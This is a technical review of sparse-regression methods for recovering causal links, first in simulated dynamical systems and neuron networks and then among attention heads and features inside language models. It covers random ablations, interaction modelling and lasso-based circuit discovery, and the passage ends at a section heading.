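Nobody has a complete list of the true links inside a language model, so nobody can count how many a regression finds. Researchers can count them in a simulated dynamical system, a set of variables that change over time according to fixed rules, such as genes that regulate each other or neurons that excite each other. They choose the wiring, simulate the system, and check whether a regression on its behaviour recovers that wiring. Regression has recovered it fairly well when researchers could disturb many units at once, and much less well when they could only observe the system.

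### One regression per variable

In a linear system, each variable's next value is a weighted sum of all the current values:

x₂(t + 1) = a₂₁x₁(t) + a₂₂x₂(t) + … + noise

Each time step supplies one row of data. The predictors are the current values of all the variables, and the outcome is the value of x₂ one step later. A non-zero coefficient a₂₁ is a direct link from x₁ to x₂. The analyst runs one regression for every variable. Time order determines the direction of each link, as layer order does in a transformer. If time is continuous, the outcome is the variable's rate of change instead of its next value. The same set-up applies to a learned world model, a network trained to predict the next state of its surroundings.

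Most systems of interest aren't linear. *Data Based Identification and Prediction of Nonlinear and Complex Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Lai and Grebogi, 2017) reviews a way to extend the regression to networks of oscillators and other nonlinear units. A sum of simple terms, such as powers and products of the variables, can approximate any smooth rule. The analyst adds a column for each term, and these columns form a function library. The regression is still linear in its coefficients, and compressed sensing applies if most of them are zero. Oscillator j has a link to oscillator i if any term containing j's variable has a non-zero coefficient in i's equation.

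SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) uses the same idea to discover equations. In the form that Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators*, give, it is a lasso of the measured rates of change on the library. Many versions instead repeat least squares and delete small coefficients each time. A standard test is the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially:

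dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A library of all terms up to squares has ten columns: a constant, the three variables, their three squares and their three pairwise products. The three equations therefore have 30 possible coefficients, of which seven are non-zero. With 50 variables, the same kind of library would have 1,326 columns.

### A network creates its own design matrix

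Here the design matrix contains the network's own activity rather than ablations chosen by the experimenter, so the unknown links also determine how the predictors correlate. *Compressed Sensing for Network Reconstruction* (Hayden, Chang and colleagues, 2014) shows that the usual recovery guarantees can fail as a result, even without noise and even when the experimenter can perturb individual units.

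One of their examples is a ring of six units in which each unit drives the next. The experimenter pushes units 1, 2 and 3, each in a separate experiment. Nothing pushes units 4, 5 and 6 directly, so they only pass on unit 3's signal. Suppose every link halves the signal. Units 4, 5 and 6 are then always a half, a quarter and an eighth of unit 3, so a different network, in which unit 3 drives units 4, 5, 6 and 1 directly, fits every measurement equally well with the same number of links.

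Basis pursuit selects the wrong network. The true link from unit 6 to unit 1 has a strength of 0.5, but a link from unit 3 to unit 1 with a strength of only 0.0625 has the same effect and a smaller l1 norm. Scaling the columns to equal size would only make the two norms equal. Hayden and colleagues show that, for a ring like this, pushing one unit per experiment gives a unique answer only after as many experiments as there are units, so sparsity does not reduce the number of experiments needed.

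Their remedy is to push several units in each experiment, so that each unit also varies independently of the units that drive it. They compared three ways of choosing which units to push:

- at random
- at random, but favouring the units pushed least so far
- by searching for groups of columns that are still linearly dependent and pushing a unit from such a group

The tests compared ways of choosing which units to push, using random networks of 20 units with at most two incoming links each. When each experiment pushed only one unit, finding a unique answer always took the maximum number of experiments. When each experiment pushed enough units at once, five experiments were sufficient with every way of choosing them, which matches the general formula of 2k + 1 experiments for k incoming links per unit. Between these two cases, the targeted search needed the fewest experiments.

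Basis pursuit, which uses the l1 penalty, needed more experiments to find the sparsest answer than were needed to make that answer unique. Its success depended on the coherence of the design matrix, roughly the largest correlation between any two columns. Stronger links raised the coherence. Suppose unit 2 equals g times unit 1 plus independent variation of the same size as unit 1's. The correlation between them is 0.45 if g is 0.5 and 0.89 if g is 2. So although strong links are the easiest to distinguish from noise, they also make the units they connect the hardest to tell apart. Hayden and colleagues cite earlier work in which more measurements didn't reduce the coherence of some simple networks below a certain level.

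### Tests with and without perturbations

Nitzan, Casadiego and Timme (2017), in *Revealing physical interaction networks from statistics of collective dynamics*, tested l1 reconstruction on larger nonlinear networks. They apply a constant push to the units and record how each unit's average value shifts. If the pushes are small, the shifts settle where the influences on each unit balance the push on it:

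J_i1 × (shift of unit 1) + … + J_iN × (shift of unit N) = −(push on unit i)

J_ij is the strength of the link from unit j to unit i. Each experiment gives one equation per unit, and the method selects the J with the smallest l1 norm. Because the method uses only averages, the recordings can be out of order or far apart in time.

The main test used 50 Goodwin oscillators, a simple model of biological clocks, with four incoming links each. By default it used 25 experiments, half the number of oscillators. The results were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Without noise the ranking was perfect. The number of experiments needed for an AUC above 0.95 grew more slowly than the network. The method also worked on a model of the gene network behind the fruit fly's daily clock, where more experiments improved the ranking and noise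 made little difference.

When true links are rare, a method can have an AUC of 0.95 and still return more false links than true ones. These networks have 200 true links and 2,250 absent ones. At that AUC, a cutoff could keep 88% of the true links and 12% of the absent ones, which would be 176 true links and about 270 false ones.

Without perturbations, the l1 penalty can do worse than simple correlation. In *Sparse dynamic network reconstruction through L1-regularization of a Lyapunov equation* (2024), Belaustegui, Ordorica Arango and colleagues simulated linear networks of ten units driven by random noise and tried to recover the wiring from the covariance matrix alone. The wiring has 100 unknown entries, but the covariance matrix supplies only 55 equations, so infinitely many wirings produce the same covariances. The wiring with the smallest l1 norm matched the true wiring less well than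 the correlations did, even though correlations can't show a link's direction.

One reason is that the networks weren't sparse enough for so few equations. A network with 20 links and ten self-effects has 30 non-zero entries, and guaranteeing a unique sparsest answer would take at least 60 equations. Belaustegui and colleagues got much better results by first using transfer entropy to estimate which links exist, then exempting those links from the penalty. Transfer entropy measures how much one unit's past improves predictions of a second unit, beyond what the second unit's own past provides. It uses the order of events, which the covariance matrix leaves out. In a typical example, adding this step raised the similarity between the recovered and true link strengths from 0.42 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

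### Why time series are a hard case for noise

A time series rarely includes rates of change, so the analyst has to estimate them from differences between readings:

estimated rate = (reading at t + Δ − reading at t) / Δ

If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a rate calculated from two successive readings a time Δ apart has an error of √2 × σ/Δ. For a signal that varies by about 1, readings accurate to 1% (σ = 0.01) taken at steps of Δ = 0.01 give an error of about 1.4, so the rate can be off by more than the signal itself. Sampling ten times as often raises the error to 14.

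The regression uses the reading at t both as a predictor and to estimate the rate of change. If the reading is too high by u, the estimated rate is too low by u/Δ, so the variable seems to fall when its reading is high. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and neither affects the rate of change of x₂. With measurement noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and a time step of Δ = 0.01, least squares gives x₂ a false self-effect of −2.7 and a false link from x₁ of +2.1. More data does not remove either error.

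Taking the difference between the readings just before and just after t avoids the shared error if errors at different times are independent. It also halves the error in the rate, to about 0.7 in the first example. But the predictors are as noisy as before, and a function library adds its own bias. Islam, Nishino and colleagues (2026) point out in *PSI-SINDy* that the square of a noisy reading is too high by σ² on average.

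To test the terms that SINDy selects, Islam and colleagues split one record into four noisier copies with independent errors. They use the first copy to select the terms, the second for the outcome, the third for the predictors, and the fourth as an instrument. This gives valid tests and confidence intervals for the selected coefficients, but the method needs Gaussian errors of known variance. It also doesn't make the selection more accurate. If the four copies share the information equally, each has twice the original noise, and the selection uses only one of them.

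### Averaging instead of differencing

Weak-form regression avoids differencing altogether. The analyst multiplies both sides of the equation dx/dt = f(x) by a weight ψ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window, and integrates over the window. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the data to the weight:

−∫ψ′(t) x(t) dt = ∫ψ(t) f(x(t)) dt

The analyst chose ψ and knows its slope ψ′ exactly. Each window gives one row of the regression, with the outcome on the left side and the weighted average of each library term on the right.

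The simplest weight is a triangle, for which the left side amounts to the average of the readings in the second half of the window minus the average in the first half, divided by half the window's length. For σ = 0.01, Δ = 0.01 and a window of 100 readings, the error in the average rate is 0.004 instead of 1.4.

The averaging removes fast signals along with the noise. In this example, an oscillation with a period of 0.5 completes one full cycle in each half of the window, so it disappears from the outcome. *Overcoming error-in-variable problem in data-driven model discovery by orthogonal distance regression* (Fung, 2025) describes the weak form as a filter that works well if sampling is much faster than the signal. Averaging also doesn't remove the bias in nonlinear terms, because the average of many squared readings is still too high by σ².

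The weak form can also fail completely when the system itself is random. Eshwar and Honnavar show this for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a variable drifts back towards zero while random kicks disturb it. A kick early in a window changes the later values there, so the predictors are correlated with the error. For this process, the correlation cancels the drift exactly, because the process behaves the same way forwards and backwards in time and so its weighted change over a window is unrelated, on average, to its weighted level. The regression therefore returns a drift of zero, whatever the true drift or the shape of the window, and adding more windows of the same width does not correct the error.

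Eshwar and Honnavar instead use weights that depend on the variable's value, so each row adds up the changes that occur while the variable is near a particular value. In a longer recording, the variable is near that value more often, so the random kicks average out and the estimates converge to the true coefficients.

### Letting the predictors move too

Ordinary regression attributes the whole misfit to the outcome. Orthogonal distance regression lets the predictors move as well, and looks for corrected data points and coefficients that together need the smallest adjustments. Fung applies it to SINDy by estimating the clean trajectory and the equation at the same time. His method minimises the sum of two main penalties:

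- the squared distance between the readings and the clean trajectory, divided by the variance of the measurement noise
- the squared mismatch between the trajectory's rates of change and the equation, divided by a small variance that allows for numerical error

The equation links each moment to the next, so neighbouring readings help correct each other. A further weak penalty keeps the coefficients from becoming huge. The method removes library terms one at a time instead of using an l1 penalty, and keeps the equation with the highest Bayesian evidence, a score that balances fit against complexity.

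Some earlier methods also estimated a clean trajectory but required it to obey the equation exactly. In a chaotic system this doesn't work for long, because tiny numerical errors grow until the trajectory leaves the data. In Fung's demonstration on the Lorenz system, this happened after about seven time units. Allowing a small mismatch with the equation let the trajectory follow the data indefinitely.

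The method reliably recovered the right terms of the Lorenz equations with noise up to 30% of the signal's standard deviation. It also did better than three earlier versions of SINDy on the Lorenz system and two other standard test systems. In all these tests, it had readings of every variable and the true size of the measurement noise.

The method fails on signals that die away. Fung tested it on a damped oscillator with 10% noise, and it returned an equation that was too simple. The numerical error shrank along with the signal, but the method treated the error as constant. The method also needs frequent readings. The largest obstacle for big networks is computing time, which grows with the square of the number of library terms. Recovering the Lorenz equations from 1,000 readings took up to 90 seconds on a laptop. By the same scaling, a network of 50 variables with 1,326 library terms would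 take most of a year.

### How a network's activity limits what can be recovered

Neuroscientists have long tried to infer how neurons are connected from their activity. Two papers from 2026 tested this on simulated neurons with known wiring. Neither used an l1 penalty, but the limits they found come largely from the recordings, so they would affect a lasso too.

Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, simulated 512 neurons in 64 small modules for 200 seconds at a time. They varied the strength of the excitatory connections, the background noise, and the length of the axons, the fibres that carry signals to other neurons. They scored every possible link with a form of transfer entropy and kept those above a cutoff. The table shows the highest share of links found and the highest share of kept links that were correct, which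 may come from different combinations of strength and noise.

| Average axon length | Links found, loose cutoff | Reported links correct, loose cutoff | Links found, strict cutoff | Reported links correct, strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 90% | 16% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 87% | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 77% | 23% | 43% | 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 66% | 22% | 26% | 48% |

Only 1% to 4% of all possible links existed, so these results are far better than guessing. Even so, at best about half of the reported links were real.

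The same wiring can be easier or harder to recover depending on the levels of excitation and noise. With strong excitation and little noise, the neurons fired in bursts across the whole network, which makes direct and indirect influences hard to separate. In a regression, the columns of X would be nearly identical. With weak excitation and a lot of noise, the neurons fired mostly at random, and their connections had little influence on the activity. Levels in between gave the best balance between finding real links and avoiding false ones. Activity was also most varied there, although the match between varied activity and good recovery was weak in the most modular networks.

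Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, got much better results under favourable conditions. They simulated 1,000 neurons that fired steadily and without synchrony, and recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours, about 100 times as long as each simulation by Barjuan and colleagues. The correlation between true and recovered connection strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones, which were four times as strong on average. These correlations measure how accurately the strengths were recovered, but not how many false links would pass a cutoff.

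Their method uses the fact that direct effects are faster than indirect ones. Each connection transmits slow fluctuations better than fast ones. In their model, when the frequency rises tenfold, a direct effect becomes about 32 times weaker, but an effect through one intermediate neuron crosses two connections and becomes 1,000 times weaker. At high enough frequencies, almost only direct effects remain, and a least-squares fit to the correlations between neurons in that range recovers the direct links. The method requires steady, unsynchronised activity, so it does not apply while the whole population moves together in large collective patterns.

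### Units that nobody recorded

An unrecorded unit that drives two recorded ones can create a false link between them, even when the regression uses only earlier values to predict later ones. Suppose a hidden unit h with variance 1 drives both x₁ and x₂ one step later, each with a strength of 1 and independent noise of variance 1. If successive values of h are independent, x₁ doesn't help to predict x₂. But if they have a correlation of 0.8, the current x₁ contains information about the current h, which drives the next x₂. Regressing the next x₂ on the current x₁ and x₂ then gives each a coefficient of 0.27, although both true values are zero, and the false link from x₂ to x₁ is just as strong.

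Lin, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Covariance*, tried to separate such links from real ones. In their simplest test, 50 visible neurons each sent connections to two others, and ten hidden neurons sent stronger input to many visible ones. They related each neuron's rate of voltage change to the voltages of all visible neurons and adjusted for the overlap between neurons. This deals with indirect links and with shared causes among the visible neurons, but not with the hidden ones. They then split the resulting table of links into two parts:

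table = S + L

An l1 penalty keeps S sparse, and a second penalty keeps L low-rank, so a few patterns across all the neurons can describe it. Real connections end up mainly in S because each involves only two neurons. A hidden neuron that affects many visible ones produces a broad pattern, which belongs in L. In the paper's simulations, including one that recorded 50 of 1,000 neurons, the method matched or outperformed a standard model of spike trains. The split depends on there being only a few hidden neurons, each with widespread effects. If a hidden neuron drives just two visible ones, the false link between them is as sparse as a real connection and can end up in S.

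Wakhloo and Mizera's frequency method also worked with hidden units, as 800 of the 1,000 neurons were unrecorded. An input shared by two neurons reaches each of them through a connection, so its effect on their correlation fades at high frequencies, as the effect of any other indirect path does.

Hidden units can also undermine the assumption that links are few. Hayden and colleagues point out that a network can be sparse for one set of variables and not for another. Suppose ten units drive a hub, and the hub drives ten others. The full network has 20 links. If the hub is missing from the recordings, the remaining network has 100 direct links, one from each of the first ten units to each of the last ten.

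## Can random ablations locate the few attention heads that a skill needs?

In simulated systems, regression recovered the connections best when researchers could disturb many units at once. Researchers can do the same with attention heads by switching off any combination of them in a working language model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 random combinations to find five heads whose removal cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41 points, from 78.5% to 37.8%. A greedy search found five heads whose removal cut accuracy by 55 points, but it needed 5,120 evaluations.

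Random ablations can find heads that a skill depends on, but they are much less reliable for heads with weak effects and can miss heads that stand in for each other.

### How the experiment works

Each run sets the outputs of a random set of heads to zero and scores the model on the same 100 questions. For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, each run switched off 2% of the heads, or about 20 of 1,024. If each head is switched off independently at this rate, about 13% of the heads stay on in all 100 runs, so the regression can't estimate their effects. Bair and colleagues therefore also tried balanced masks, which switch off every head in about the same number of runs, in this case two. Balanced masks worked at least as well as independent masks on all four skills tested, using no more runs. On GSM8K, switching off the heads found with 100 balanced masks lowered the score by 48 points, compared with 40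 points for the heads found with 200 independent masks.

The next step is to fit a lasso with an intercept and take the five most negative coefficients. The penalty has little effect on which coefficients are selected. If accuracy runs from 0 to 100, their λ of 0.01 removes only effects smaller than about half a point. They report that a larger λ sets so many coefficients to zero that the ranking becomes useless.

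The figure of 100 evaluations does not include the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues suggest trying 100, 200 and 300 masks with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads ablated, and keeping the setting whose top heads do the most damage when ablated. With separate masks for each setting, this takes 1,800 evaluations. Ablating each head individually takes 1,024, and ablating the five heads this method ranks as most important lowers the score by 48 points. The best setting differed between models and skills, so the regression clearly saves work only when a researcher already knows a good setting.

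### Four skills in six models

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost without its top five heads, averaged over three random seeds. For swearing, it shows the percentage drop in the number of swear words.

| Model | Heads | Mathematics | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 41 | 12 | 80 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 41 | 10 | 36 | 20 |
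| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 23 | 7 | 73 | 33 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 23 | 36 | 33 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 61 | 35 | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 32 | 49 | 22 | 17 |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points and the coding score by 1, so most of the mathematics loss is specific to the chosen heads. The swearing results are much less certain because the test had only 12 prompts and the loss for Qwen-2.5-14B had a standard deviation of 30 points across seeds.

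The table gives little support to Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate their skills more. Among the Llama models, the loss in mathematics accuracy rises from 23 points in the smallest to 41 in the largest, but the smallest model originally scored only 33. As a share of the original accuracy, the loss falls from 69% to 52%.

The heads found on GSM8K also matter for plain arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing them lowered the arithmetic score by 60 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the heads found in the same way lowered the score by only 2 points, so those heads serve something narrower than mathematics in general.

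A test's format can also mislead the search. When Bair and colleagues looked for heads behind hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.2-3B, they found one whose removal pushed accuracy close to guessing on both the hazard questions and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores on most tasks in other formats hardly changed. The regression finds heads that the score depends on, and the model may need those heads to answer multiple-choice questions rather than to recall the knowledge being tested.

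### Correlation and noise in this design

The experimenter sets the masks, so the predictors have no measurement error and their columns correlate only by chance. These correlations can still be large when each head is off in only two of 100 runs. There are 4,950 ways to choose two runs, so nearly one head in five is off in the same two runs as some other head. Those heads have identical columns, so the data can't show which of them caused a drop. Each head also shares one of its two runs with about 40 others, and its column has a correlation of about 0.5 with each of theirs.

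All the measurement noise is in the outcome. A score on 100 questions estimates a model's general accuracy with a standard error of up to 5 points. Every run uses the same questions, so part of this error is constant and the intercept absorbs it. The remaining noise comes from chance in which answers a mask changes and from interactions between the heads that are off.

Suppose scores scatter by 5 points around the additive formula. By the rough limit for Gaussian predictors given earlier, 100 runs with 2% of heads off can reliably detect only heads that lower the score by more than about 26 points when switched off. With 300 runs, the limit falls to about 9 points. When the method was applied to GSM8K in one case, switching off the top head alone lowered the score by 28 points, an effect large enough to detect with 100 runs.

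### Disagreement with single-head ablation

Bair and colleagues also checked their lists against the heads that did the most damage when ablated alone. Recall is the share of those heads that the regression found:

| Runs | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

They say the figures are low because only a few heads matter. Ablating both L15H13 (layer 15, head 13) and L16H21 lowers performance by 35 points. The other heads have weak effects, so two noisy methods will rank them differently.

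This is convincing for the top five and top ten, partly because single-head ablation is a noisy standard. Suppose removing a head that the skill doesn't need changes 10 of the 100 answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong. The score then typically moves by about 3 points, and among 1,000 such heads, the largest drop from chance alone will seem to be about 10 points.

The explanation doesn't cover the top two heads, the ones that matter. With 100 runs, the regression ranked only one of them in its own top two on average. In the run that Bair and colleagues list in full, L16H21 comes fourth. Taking five heads leaves room for such errors, and more runs reduce them. With 300 runs, ablating the five heads lowered the score by 52 points on average, close to the 55-point drop for the heads found by greedy search.

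Bair and colleagues also cite outside evidence for the two heads. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second.

### Heads that every task needs

The regression also selects some heads that are not specific to one skill. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head L1H29 lowered accuracy by 77 points on GSM8K and by an average of 38 points on the general benchmarks, and reduced accuracy on one coding test to zero. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems, and on one coding test it answered every question with a function that checks for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, mostly in the first two layers, and removed them from the lists for each skill.

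The low collateral damage in the main results therefore depends partly on this filtering. A regression on one task can't separate universal heads from specialised ones, so a researcher has to test the candidates on other tasks.

Universal heads also make the regression harder. Suppose a harmless head is off in two runs, and L1H29 is also off in one of them. The average loss over those two runs is at least 38 points, more than for the strongest mathematics head. The lasso can usually attribute the loss to L1H29, because one large coefficient for L1H29 explains both runs in which it was off. Explaining them with two harmless heads would take two large coefficients and double the penalty. But a run with near-zero accuracy contains almost no information about the other heads that were off.

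### Two interchangeable heads

The regression's additivity assumption fails, for example, if two heads can each do the same job and the model loses 40 points only when both are off. Ablating either one alone causes no loss, so a researcher would conclude that neither matters.

Random ablation does better. If every head is off in 10% of runs, then whenever the first head is off, the second is also off 10% of the time. The average loss from switching off the first head is therefore 0.1 × 40, or 4 points, and the same is true of the second. The result depends on how many heads each run switches off:

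| Heads off per run | Loss per head in the regression | Runs in 100 with both off |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.8 points | 0.04 |
| 10% | 4 points | 1 |
| 50% | 20 points | 25 |

If each run switches off 2% of the heads, as Bair and colleagues did for GSM8K, 100 runs will almost certainly never switch off both heads together. At 10%, only about one run will, so the estimate depends on that run. At 50%, the pair is easy to detect in principle, but a model without half its heads hardly works. Even with unlimited data, the regression at 10% predicts that removing both heads loses about 8 points, a fifth of the true loss.

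The opposite error occurs when a skill needs both heads and removing either one lowers performance by the full 40 points. Single ablation estimates an effect of 40 points for each head, and random ablation at 10% estimates 36. Both methods find the heads, but adding the two effects gives about twice the true loss.

Because the masks are random, the coefficients can be read as causal effects even when the heads' effects are not additive. With enough runs and no penalty, each coefficient estimates the average effect of switching off one head in a model whose other heads are also switched off at random, at the chosen rate. This can differ from the effect of switching off the same head in the intact model.

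### How well do the effects add up?

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, had earlier tested how well an additive formula predicts the results of new ablations. Their method, COAR, also regresses a model's output on random ablations, but it uses ordinary least squares and much smaller components, such as single filters in an image classifier or rows of a weight matrix. The regression predicts the model's margin on one example, which is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.

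The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual margins for new random ablations of the same size. The first two models classify images, and the other two are language models.

| Model | Components | Runs | Components off per run | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
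| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the formula accounts for roughly 40% of the variance, and 0.85 means roughly 70%. The rest comes from interactions and estimation error. For ResNet-50, adding up the effects of ablating each component alone gave a correlation of only 0.34. The formula does better partly because each effect is measured while other components are also off, as in the example of the two heads.

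The formula works best for damage similar to that in the training runs. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of the components instead of 10%.

All four COAR experiments used more runs than there were components, so the method doesn't save measurements through sparsity. It does find components that matter. In one test, Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier to respond to a planted blue square, and its accuracy on images containing the square fell to 37%. Ablating 25 components chosen by COAR raised that accuracy to 84% and changed accuracy on normal images by no more than 1%.

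### Backup heads in a known circuit

A small circuit in GPT-2 small contains a real example of interchangeable heads. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

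Ablating heads one at a time ranks a backup above another head only 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect twice, with the three main heads on and then off, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This raises the figure to 94%. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any measurement of individual heads in the intact model.

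Their method requires knowing the main heads in advance. Random masks don't require this, but they rarely turn off all three main heads together, which is the condition needed. This happens in one run out of 1,000 with 10% of heads off, and one in 125,000 with 2% off.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such heads are dormant. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. They varied the main signal gradually in four language models during a true-or-false task. For 68 of 81 later units (mostly neurons), the contribution to the answer changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these units opposed it. In the GPT-2 small circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test changed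 in the same way, and all seven heads opposed the signal.

Ablation effects aren't additive under this account either. Suppose one head adds 10 to the margin, and a later component subtracts 30% of what the head adds, leaving 7. Ablating the head lowers the margin by 7, which understates its contribution of 10. Ablating only the later component raises the margin by 3. These effects sum to a loss of 4, but ablating both components causes a loss of 7. Switching components fully on or off can't distinguish a backup that activates only when the head is ablated from a component that always subtracts part of the head's contribution, because only intermediate strengths show whether the response is gradual.

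Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zero ablation and mean ablation remove different amounts of the signal, depending on the data. The coefficients can therefore change with the replacement value. The choice made little difference for the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where setting them to zero lowered the score by 41 points and setting them to their average lowered it by 36.

### Adding interactions to the regression

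A regression can include interactions by adding a column for each pair of heads, set to one when both heads are off. A model with 1,024 heads needs 523,776 of these columns for pairs alone. SPEX, an earlier method, makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few components. It still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 components.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by also assuming that the parts of an important interaction usually have important effects of their own. They fitted a series of small decision trees to the results of random ablations, then converted the trees into a list of individual effects and interactions. The pair of interchangeable heads satisfies the assumption when half the heads are off, because each of the two then has an average effect of 20 points. The trees performed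 poorly in simulations where the parts of an interaction had no effects of their own.

Butler and colleagues tested the method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three groups of three layers each, with 96 heads per group. For each group, they ran 5,000 random ablations on 120 questions, switching off about half of the group's heads each time. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used ProxySPEX and a lasso to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions.

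ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than the lasso for every layer group and every number of heads kept. So accounting for interactions helps when removing many heads, although accuracy was measured on 111 questions and has a standard error of up to about 5 points. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that removing heads improved the model's performance in some cases.

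In the early layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in later layers, mainly between heads of the same layer. The procedure may account for some of these interactions, because Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in a layer to make up for the missing ones, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were on. But they did this in all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase with depth. The experiment ablated only three neighbouring layers at a time, so it couldn't detect interactions between distant layers.

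Bair and colleagues argue that their task doesn't require modelling interactions between heads. With 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, their lasso found five heads whose ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 41 points. With 500 runs over only 96 heads, ProxySPEX found heads whose ablation lowered it by 42 points. This is a weak test of whether interactions matter, because L15H13 and L16H21 both have strong effects of their own and lie in the three layers that ProxySPEX searched. Butler and colleagues also used ten times as many runs.

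### Necessary, sufficient or directly linked

These experiments bear on three different claims about a head or a set of heads.

The claim that the skill needs these heads has the best support. Removing them damages the skill far more than removing random heads, on full test sets and with either replacement value. "Needs" is a little strong for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, which still solves 38% of the problems without them. The evidence is stronger for the set than for each head in it, because a list of five can include heads that happened to be removed in the same runs as an important one. The skill may also need heads that are not on the list, because a backup may have hidden the effect of removing them.

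The evidence suggests that the heads a skill needs are not enough to perform it. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a skill and switched off most of the others, and the model performed badly. Butler and colleagues came closer to testing sufficiency, but their reduced models kept all the heads in the other 29 layers and every MLP layer.

None of these regressions tests whether one head directly affects another, because the only outcome is the model's final output. An interaction between two heads isn't evidence of a direct link either, since most of the interactions in later layers were between heads in the same layer, which work in parallel and can't affect each other.

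L15H13 and L16H21 are in neighbouring layers, so the first could supply information to the second. Alternatively, each could independently pass one of the two numbers to later layers. Path patching from L15H13 to L16H21 could show which is the case.

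## Can links between features be read from recorded activations alone?

Recorded activations can be used to shortlist likely links between features, but not to establish which of those links are real. Yin and colleagues propose CircuitLasso, a method that needs no ablations and treats each component in turn as the outcome, whereas the ablation experiments on attention heads used only the model's score. On small networks with known connections, CircuitLasso was nearly as accurate as the best gradient-based method and three times as fast. Nobody has counted how many of the links it finds between features in real language models are false.

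### A lasso for every component

Yin and colleagues record N components on M prompts and put the values in a table H, with one row per component and one column per prompt. They then look for the table of weights A that minimises

(sum of the squared entries of H − AᵀH) + λ × (sum of the absolute entries of A)

Row j of AᵀH is the prediction of component j from the other components, and a non-zero entry in row i and column j of A is a link from component i to component j.

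Without a further rule, each component would be the best predictor of itself, and two components could each seem to drive the other. General methods for inferring causes must search for an order in which causes come before effects, and this search takes most of the computation. A transformer's architecture already fixes the order. Yin and colleagues set each entry of A to zero unless component i comes before component j in the forward pass, counting attention before MLP within a layer. The problem then splits into one ordinary lasso per component, with all the earlier components as predictors.

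There are too many features to regress on several earlier layers at once, so the method regresses the features of one layer on those of a single earlier layer, usually the one just before. Both versions of the method first average each component's value over all the tokens of a prompt, leaving one number per component per prompt.

Theorems about inferring causes from recordings typically assume that every common cause has been recorded, that the noise behaves in certain ways, and that the formula has the right form. Yin and colleagues state that these assumptions hold only approximately in a transformer, so they offer no proof that the method finds the true links. They describe the output as a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components influence which, and warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

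"Finding causal links inside trained models with l1-regularised regression" argues that the map is conservative, because a real dependence almost always leaves some non-zero linear coefficient and the penalty removes weak coefficients whatever their source. But an unlisted common cause can produce a strong coefficient between two unrelated components, and the penalty will keep it. The paper also suggests that the lasso still finds roughly the right set of links when the linear formula is only moderately wrong, but this depends on the irrepresentable condition, which the paper doesn't check.

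### Seventeen networks with known wiring

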